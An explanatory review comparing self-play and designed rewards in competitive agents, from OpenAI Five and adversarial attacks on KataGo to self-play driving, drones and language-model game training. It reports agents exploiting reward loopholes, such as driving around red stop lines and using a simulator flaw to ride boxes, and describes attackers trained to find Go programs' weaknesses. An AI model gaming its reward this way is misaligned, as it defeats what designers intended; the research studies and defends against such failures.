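The horizon was also probably not the main cause, since the agent later beat OG without a longer horizon, and Rerun did better still with a shorter one. OpenAI credited the improvement since August to eight times more training compute, and reported that the version that played OG won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost at The International.

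The team may have made matters worse just before the tournament. Berner and colleagues recall trying risky changes to the training settings in the last few days, including repeated changes to the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network. They concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose such settings.

Zhang also told WIRED that the agent had trouble adjusting immediately to something it hadn't seen before. This comment fits the limits of self-play better than the remark about planning does. The network's parameters did not change during a match, so if the agent had no useful response to a strategy, it could not learn one during that match. A longer horizon would not have given it experience against that strategy.

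### The public test of 2019

After the OG match, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five from April 18 to 21, 2019. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat the one-against-one bot and wanted to find out how far this was true of OpenAI Five. Writing just after the match, Irpan fully expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, a trick that the agent would have trouble with.

The agent's 99.4% win rate over 7,257 games included only 42 losses, to 29 of the 3,193 teams that took part. But people abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games that it won, some of them right after choosing heroes. Leaving those games out gives

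4,075 / 4,117 = 99.0%

so the agent lost one game in 98 instead of one in 173. The lower rate is probably a little unfair to it, because many people who quit were already losing.

The 29 winning teams won 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once. A team could have won repeatedly because it had found a reliable trick, or because it was very good and played many games. Berner and colleagues do not describe how these teams won, so we can't tell from the test whether Irpan was right.

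The win rate also depends on which teams played. If 1% of teams knew a strategy that always worked and OpenAI Five beat everyone else, it would still win 99% of its games. Teams played only 2.3 games each on average, so most had little chance to look for such a strategy. The test is good evidence that OpenAI Five was very hard for the public to beat, but much weaker evidence that it had no serious gaps.

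### Skills that stayed weak

Some skills, such as timing an action to an exact frame, stayed weak even though the agent could practice them in every game. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and the agent made a decision every fourth frame. An extra output let it delay an action by up to three frames, or a tenth of a second. In June 2018, OpenAI wrote that frame-perfect timing was "trivial" for the agent. But Berner and colleagues later found that the agent did not learn to use the delay, and that acting at the start of each four-frame period worked better.

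The paper does not explain why. A tenth of a second seldom changes the result of an action, so the reward would have given the network little information about which delay to choose. The copies it played against did not use precise delays either, so it did not need them to keep up.

The agent also had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, a spell that the hero Earthshaker uses to raise a long ridge of rock. The ridge can cut off an enemy's escape, but in the wrong place it can block a teammate. Berner and colleagues write that this difficulty made Earthshaker worse than other heroes in the training games.

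Self-play may have made this weakness harder to correct, because if no copy of the agent could use Fissure well, the agent also had little practice against a well-placed one. The hero selection program gave Earthshaker a low value, which partly hid the problem in matches. A human who plays Earthshaker well might get a stronger hero than that value implied.

OpenAI Five was also weak at last-hitting, even though the skill had its own reward term. Blitz judged its last-hitting about average in June 2018. The one-against-one bot had been much better a year earlier. OpenAI estimated that it could land about 97 last hits in ten minutes on an empty lane, compared with 70 for a scripted bot and a theoretical maximum of 101. OpenAI extrapolated the 97 because the bot destroyed the tower before ten minutes had passed.

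The two judgments measure different things, since an empty lane has no opponent to interfere. Still, the earlier bot shows that reinforcement learning could teach last-hitting very well. The five-hero agent had to learn to play several heroes and had many other ways to earn reward, and it could win fights and towers with mediocre last-hitting. Its opponents had the same weakness, so it did not fall behind them in gold.

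At least one gap came from the agent's inputs rather than from self-play. For a time, the inputs left out the areas where Shrapnel, a spell that rains projectiles on the ground, was active. Heroes learned to walk out of such an area when their health fell, but they could not learn to avoid entering it, and more varied opponents would not have helped.

### Opponents that trained to beat Go programs

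Wang and colleagues trained a separate agent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. OpenAI did not report a similar experiment with OpenAI Five. Like OpenAI Five, KataGo learned through self-play, but it had no rewards comparable to those for gold or towers, so its weaknesses cannot be a side effect of that kind of shaping.

The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker began with random parameters, so the researchers first matched it against earlier versions of KataGo and gave its opponent more search time as the attacker improved.

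The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to prevent this mistake and trained a new attacker. It exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring.

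This attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. But amateurs could beat the attacker easily. Human experts also learned its strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

The attacker's weakness against amateurs may explain why self-play missed the strategy. A copy of KataGo that played only part of the attack would make bad moves and lose, so training would steer it away from those moves before it learned the whole attack. A program trained only to beat one fixed opponent has a stronger incentive to keep searching for that opponent's particular mistakes.

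Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first came from KataGo's developer, who since December 2022 had started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained the ring. For the second, the researchers put another version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to check whether KataGo's network design was to blame.

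New attackers beat all three. The table gives some of their results and the number of search steps the defending program used per move.

| Defending program | Attack | Search steps | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
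| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped. After the nine rounds, the new attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps. Over those rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo against them. But the attackers could then use a slightly different ring, which KataGo again misjudged, though a human would find it no harder to handle.

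Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They did not test a Go program that learned another way, so the cause could also be deep learning more generally. They suggest training against a larger and more varied set of attacks, or using methods that maintain a population of different strategies.

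The newest version of KataGo they tested dates from May 2024. The program has changed since, with its latest release in August 2026, so their win rates do not apply to the current version. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) still used the attack on KataGo as an example of how agents in multi-player settings can fail. It also describes MADRID, a faster way to find weaknesses that does not require training an attacker. MADRID searches for varied game situations in which an existing agent plays badly. Developers could add those situations to the training games. This would still be targeted training, but they would no longer have to wait for an opponent like Pajkatt to expose the weaknesses.

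## How have other competitive systems divided the work between self-play and designed rewards?

Self-play can leave an agent unprepared for unfamiliar opponents, and a designed reward can teach it to pursue something other than winning, so teams that train competitive agents have to decide how much to rely on each. OpenAI Five kept its shaped reward until the end of training. Other teams have phased out the shaped reward, used an automatic search to set its weights, or rewarded little beyond the game's objective.

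### Phasing out a dense reward

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated two-legged and four-legged bodies to compete one against one at sumo wrestling, penalty kicks, a race and a blocking game. In sumo, the winner received 1,000 and the loser −1,000. An agent that moves at random can hardly stand, so it almost never wins. The researchers therefore added a dense reward for basics such as standing up and moving toward the goal, and combined the two:

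reward = α × movement reward + (1 − α) × reward for the result

The factor α fell steadily to zero, usually within the first 10–15% of training. Without this early phase, the agents could not find the reward for winning.

Most of the skills that appeared had no reward term. In the blocking game, one humanoid raised a hand to stop its opponent, which learned to duck. One wrestler charged, and the other stepped aside at the edge of the ring. The kicker moved quickly left and right near the ball to mislead the keeper. However, the researchers kept two extra rewards for the keeper, one for touching the ball and one for still standing at the end, because these made its defending look more realistic.

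To test the phase-out, Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that received both the movement reward and the reward for winning throughout training. These agents lost clearly to those whose movement reward was phased out. The wrestlers just stood and moved toward the center of the ring, and the kicker carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it.

The published weights help explain the wrestlers' passivity. A humanoid earned 5 for every step it stayed upright. With the discount factor of 0.995, standing up forever is worth

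5 / (1 − 0.995) = 1,000

which is as much as an immediate win. Winning also ends the match, and with it the reward for standing. This leaves out some smaller terms and the penalty for a draw, but a wrestler that could stay on its feet clearly had little to gain from a risky attack.

OpenAI Five's time weighting, by contrast, reduced the shaped reward only within each game and restored it to full strength at the start of the next.

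The choice of opponents mattered too. Bansal and colleagues trained four groups of sumo wrestlers against opponents from different parts of the training history, then had the groups play each other. Humanoids that had trained only against the latest version won 25% of these games, while those that had met versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. Four-legged wrestlers did best when their opponents came from the whole history, winning 50% of games, compared with 34% for those trained only against the latest version. The researchers suspect that an untrained humanoid falls over on its own, so its opponent learns nothing, while an untrained four-legged wrestler is still hard to push out of a small ring. OpenAI Five's rule for choosing past opponents avoided this problem automatically.

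Some of what the sumo humanoids learned was useful outside the ring. A sumo humanoid that had not trained in wind stayed upright for an average of 372 steps in the weakest simulated wind tested, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk.

*HARL-A* (2025), a set of test environments for simulated robots, follows a similar order. Its four-legged sumo robots learn to walk, then to push a block out of the arena, and then to fight each other for a reward based on the result.

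### Tool use in hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), did not need a reward for basic movement because their bodies were simple round objects that could slide, turn, and grab or lock things. The hiders received +1 at each step if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other reward term was a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area.

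Teams received this reward at every step except during a preparation phase at the start of each game. It was frequent but not shaped, since it directly measured whether a team was achieving the goal of the game. A team could not collect it while playing badly, whereas OpenAI Five's heroes could earn reward by gathering gold in a game they lost.

The play area contained boxes and ramps, but the agents received no direct reward for using them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. After only 10 million more, the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there.

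The researchers expected the progression to end there. But after 380 million games in total, seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. Hiders then learned to lock every box before building. Box riding was emergent, but it depended on a flaw in the simulation, which let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. OpenAI Five's constant attacks similarly first grew out of its extra couriers.

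Baker and colleagues compared competition in hide-and-seek with a curiosity reward, which an agent earns by reaching situations it has rarely seen. The curious agent moved boxes a great deal when novelty was measured only by the boxes' positions, but much less when it was measured by everything the agent could observe. The curiosity reward therefore worked well only if a designer first specified that boxes were interesting, whereas competing against opponents gave agents a reason to use boxes without that specification.

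Competition alone was not enough, however. Fewer of the six stages appeared when the play area was randomized less. Training also failed with batches of 16,000 or fewer pieces of experience, while agents trained with batches of 32,000 or more reached the stage where hiders locked the ramps away. The skills were also hard to reuse. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did only slightly better than the comparison agents on three of five new tasks.

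### Letting evolution set the weights

DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in *Quake III Arena*, a first-person shooter. Two teams try to take each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Another agent, trained with a hand-tuned reward, improved but leveled off below strong human players.

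DeepMind's Capture the Flag system trained 30 agents together, each with its own reward function. The game already awards points for events such as capturing a flag, and each agent had its own weights for converting those points into reward. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to maximize its weighted reward. A slower process compared the agents by how often they won and replaced weak ones with slightly altered copies of stronger ones, including their reward weights.

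At OpenAI, people set the reward weights themselves, guided by the agent's rating. DeepMind automated this step for its Capture the Flag agents, so its researchers didn't have to judge how much a flag capture was worth compared with other events. They still relied on the game designers' decisions about which events should earn points.

The agents learned to defend their base and to wait in the enemy's base for its flag to reappear. They also learned to follow a teammate carrying the flag, but stopped midway through training. On maps that neither side had seen, a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans.

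Part of the agents' lead over the hand-tuned version may have come from other changes, including more varied opponents and a network that processed events on two time scales. Two professional game testers played against a fixed pair of the final agents for twelve hours and ended up winning 25% of games and drawing 6.3%. This was a stricter test of robustness than OpenAI's public event because the testers had so much practice against the same pair.

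### Leagues and larger hero pools

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 agent for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, began by imitating human games. It then trained in a league that included opponents trained to find its weaknesses. Such a league can expose some of the gaps that ordinary self-play leaves, like those in the Go programs, but someone has to design the different kinds of opponent.

Tencent's agents for *Honor of Kings*, a mobile game of the same genre as Dota 2, are the systems most similar to OpenAI Five. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that they could defeat top human players with a pool of 40 heroes, compared with 17 for OpenAI Five.

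Tencent trained for the larger pool of heroes in stages. It first trained several teacher networks, then taught a student network to reproduce their decisions. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), the student then trained with random line-ups from all 40 heroes. A search program chose heroes before each match, as in OpenAI Five.

The difference in hero numbers overstates Tencent's advantage because, as the review points out, *Honor of Kings* has a smaller map than Dota 2, fewer abilities and items, and usually shorter games. Still, the student did not have to learn every hero from scratch alongside all the others, which may have made the larger pool manageable.

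### Driving among unpredictable copies

Recent self-play research has moved beyond games to driving. Each driver wants to reach their own destination and can get in the others' way, though they aren't opponents in the usual sense. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a network to control up to 150 cars, cyclists and pedestrians at once in a simulator called Gigaflow, without using recordings of human driving.

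The paper calls the reward "minimalistic," but it has nine terms, which cover reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, abrupt movements, lane position, speed, reversing, crossing the line at a red light, and the passage of time. Most have a practical purpose. The speed reward, for example, made early learning faster and helped agents avoid gridlock. The time penalty stopped whenever a vehicle was stationary, so agents weren't penalized for waiting at an intersection.

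The training program chose the reward weights at random for each agent and gave each agent its own weights as input. As a result, some drivers were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. OpenAI had briefly randomized team spirit in the same way and found no benefit. In Gigaflow, the variation mainly exposed each driver to vehicles whose behavior it couldn't predict, because it couldn't see their weights.

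The designers also impaired some of the driving agents. Up to 5% sometimes could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked hard at arbitrary moments. The network learned only from the experience of the unimpaired agents around them.

When future rewards are discounted, an agent may earn more by running a long red light, because reaching its next goal sooner can outweigh the penalty. The researchers limited red lights in training to 10 seconds instead of raising the penalty, so that careful drivers never had a reason to run one. The trained agents also waited at the much longer lights in some tests.

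The amount of training determined which skills appeared. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the agents left their lanes and crashed. By 5 billion steps they had learned to merge, but agents in the leftmost lane usually still failed. At 100 billion, all of them got through reliably. A full run used more than a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion kilometers of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight GPUs.

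The finished policy beat the best specialized systems on three driving benchmarks. In 44,097 scenarios based on recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions, only five of which the researchers judged both avoidable and the policy's fault. In a separate simulation, it drove an average of more than 3 million kilometers between incidents. That result is weaker evidence of how it would drive among unfamiliar drivers, because all the other drivers were copies of the same policy with their weights set for safety.

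### Which traffic rules emerge?

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a system like Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu, where they eventually want to use it in a real car. Their policies did much worse than Gigaflow's, scoring about 30 points on one standard set of routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. But their networks were a tenth of the size, and the better of their two policies had 57 years of simulated experience instead of 9,500, so the gap doesn't show that the general approach is unreliable. The paper is useful for its detailed account of what the agents did and did not learn.

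The vehicles learned some conventions almost perfectly. When they started in the wrong lane for a turn, they changed lanes correctly in 127 of 128 situations. The reward had no term for choosing the correct turning lane, although it did favor reaching waypoints and following the lanes.

Right of way did not emerge. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road that was supposed to yield. No collisions occurred, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the yield lines from the agents changed the outcome of only one encounter. The agents had evidently found their own way of deciding who goes first, which worked because both vehicles used the same policy. A human driver on the main road would not know it. In tests with other kinds of drivers, two of the policy's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it did not yield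 at a four-way stop.

The designed rewards also had gaps. A vehicle lost reward if it crossed a red stop line, but each line covered only the lanes entering the intersection. Some vehicles avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the rest occurred because training and the test had different rules for when a vehicle has entered an intersection. Sisask and colleagues don't know why Gigaflow's policy committed very few violations, even though its reward for traffic lights was, as far as they could tell, very similar.

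The random weights produced varied drivers, but some collided often, and a careful driver could do little to avoid them. Vehicles with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs of vehicles would include such a vehicle.

Sisask and colleagues propose more training and larger networks, but also more explicit guidance. A penalty for running a red light would close the loophole. They have not found a general way to compute whether a vehicle has yielded, so they suggest learning such behavior from human drivers.

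*SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behavior as one of the main obstacles to using self-play for driving on real roads, since a policy that maximizes reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. It therefore adds a reward for driving behavior that is likely under a large model of human traffic. *TerraZero* (2026) objects to a related method, which penalizes departures from recorded driving, because it keeps self-play from exploring beyond the recordings.

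*SHRED* (2026) still trains without human examples. It gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists separate rewards and physics, whereas Gigaflow used the same motion model for all of them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) keeps self-play but replaces reinforcement learning with a form of imitation, because learning to drive directly from camera-like images would otherwise take too much experience.

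### Drones that must not crash

Designers working with robots have another reason to keep dense rewards, since some ways of winning would destroy the machine. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team of simulated drones to catch another drone in a net. Each pursuer gained 10 for a catch, and the target lost 10. A drone that crashed or left the arena lost 30, three times the penalty for being caught.

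Gavin and Bronz designed several reward terms to discourage unwanted behavior. The target quickly learned to fly close to the walls, where the pursuers tended not to follow, so the designers penalized it for approaching the walls. When the penalties for colliding with each other were mild, the pursuers were slow to learn useful formations, so the designers made these collisions end the game with a penalty of 10. They also gave neither side a reward when the other crashed. OpenAI had made its rewards zero-sum to keep both teams fighting, but here that would have encouraged drones to win by forcing their opponents into the ground.

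The opponents came from a growing pool of past policies. Half of the games were against the latest one, and the rest favored difficult opponents. If the current policy scored x (from 0 to 1) against a past one, that past policy was drawn with weight (1 − x)². An opponent against which the policy scored 0.5 therefore appeared 25 times as often as one against which it scored 0.9. Gavin and Bronz found that this selection produced more robust policies. They also saw cooperative tactics emerge among the pursuers, although each pursuer was rewarded separately for approaching the target.

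Training took only about five and a half hours on one graphics card. But the arena had no obstacles, every drone knew the others' exact positions, and the target had to stay near the center. A pursuer trained under these conditions may rely on them, so the results provide little evidence yet about whether it could catch a stranger's drone outdoors.

### Language models that play each other

Self-play with language models usually has a different goal. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a very small version of poker, and a negotiation game, mainly to see whether this would improve their reasoning outside the games. One model played both sides, and the reward depended only on the result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

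This worked without a shaped reward partly because the games last only a few turns. The models had also already been trained on text, so they did not have to discover by chance how to make a move.

Training on all three games raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7%. Training on poker alone produced a score of 43.4%, so the other two games added little to this average. The improvement was much smaller for models that had already had more training, such as one specialized in reasoning, which rose from 60.4% to 61.8%.

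Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, instead of using self-play. The model won none of its games at first and 62.5% by the late stages, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. They conclude that it had learned to exploit one opponent. In self-play, the model's win rate against a slightly older version stayed between 50% and 53%, so the games remained difficult.

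Win-only self-play did need one technical correction. In tic-tac-toe the first player has an advantage, so some of its wins say nothing about how well it played. Liu and colleagues subtract the average reward that the model has recently earned in the same game and position:

adjusted reward = reward − recent average for that game and player

If the first player's average reward is 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. Noise in the learning signal was enough to cause this, even though nobody had rewarded shorter reasoning.

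The scores alone don't make clear what the models learned. Liu and colleagues used another language model to look for patterns in the written reasoning. Working through a problem case by case was about as common in mathematics solutions (71%) as in games (72%), while calculating expected values was much rarer in mathematics (28%, against 78%). This is consistent with skills transferring from games to mathematics. But the original model won only 0.2% of games against a fixed opponent in Pig Dice, a simple dice game outside the training set. The trained versions won at least 97%, and so did an ordinary model trained to follow instructions. Across six games, that ordinary model won 57.6% and the best self-play model 59.5%. Self-play may therefore have partly taught the models to follow a game's instructions and answer in the required form.

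### The trade-off

These systems differ too much to rank, and few of them varied the reward and the opponents separately. Their results still show what designed rewards and self-play each tend to contribute.

| | Designed rewards | Opponents and training games |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning | The wrestlers needed a movement reward to start learning. In capture the flag, a win-only agent learned nothing. | Long chains of discoveries can be slow. Seekers rode boxes only after 380 million games. |
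| Predictability of style | Good for behavior that is easy to measure, apart from loopholes such as driving around a red stop line. | Poor. The Tartu drivers avoided each other but ignored right of way. |
| Designer effort | High when each unwanted habit needs a new term, as with the drones. Evolution reduced this work in capture the flag. | High in a different way. Gigaflow needed varied vehicles, traffic lights and deliberately erratic drivers. |
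| Strength reached | A permanent movement reward made the wrestlers weaker, and a hand-tuned reward left the capture-the-flag agent below strong humans. | Older opponents raised the humanoid wrestlers' win rate from 25% to 63%. |
| Robustness to strangers | Random weights gave Gigaflow's agents varied company in training. | Gigaflow's policy coped well with unfamiliar traffic, but two testers still beat the capture-the-flag agents in a quarter of games. |
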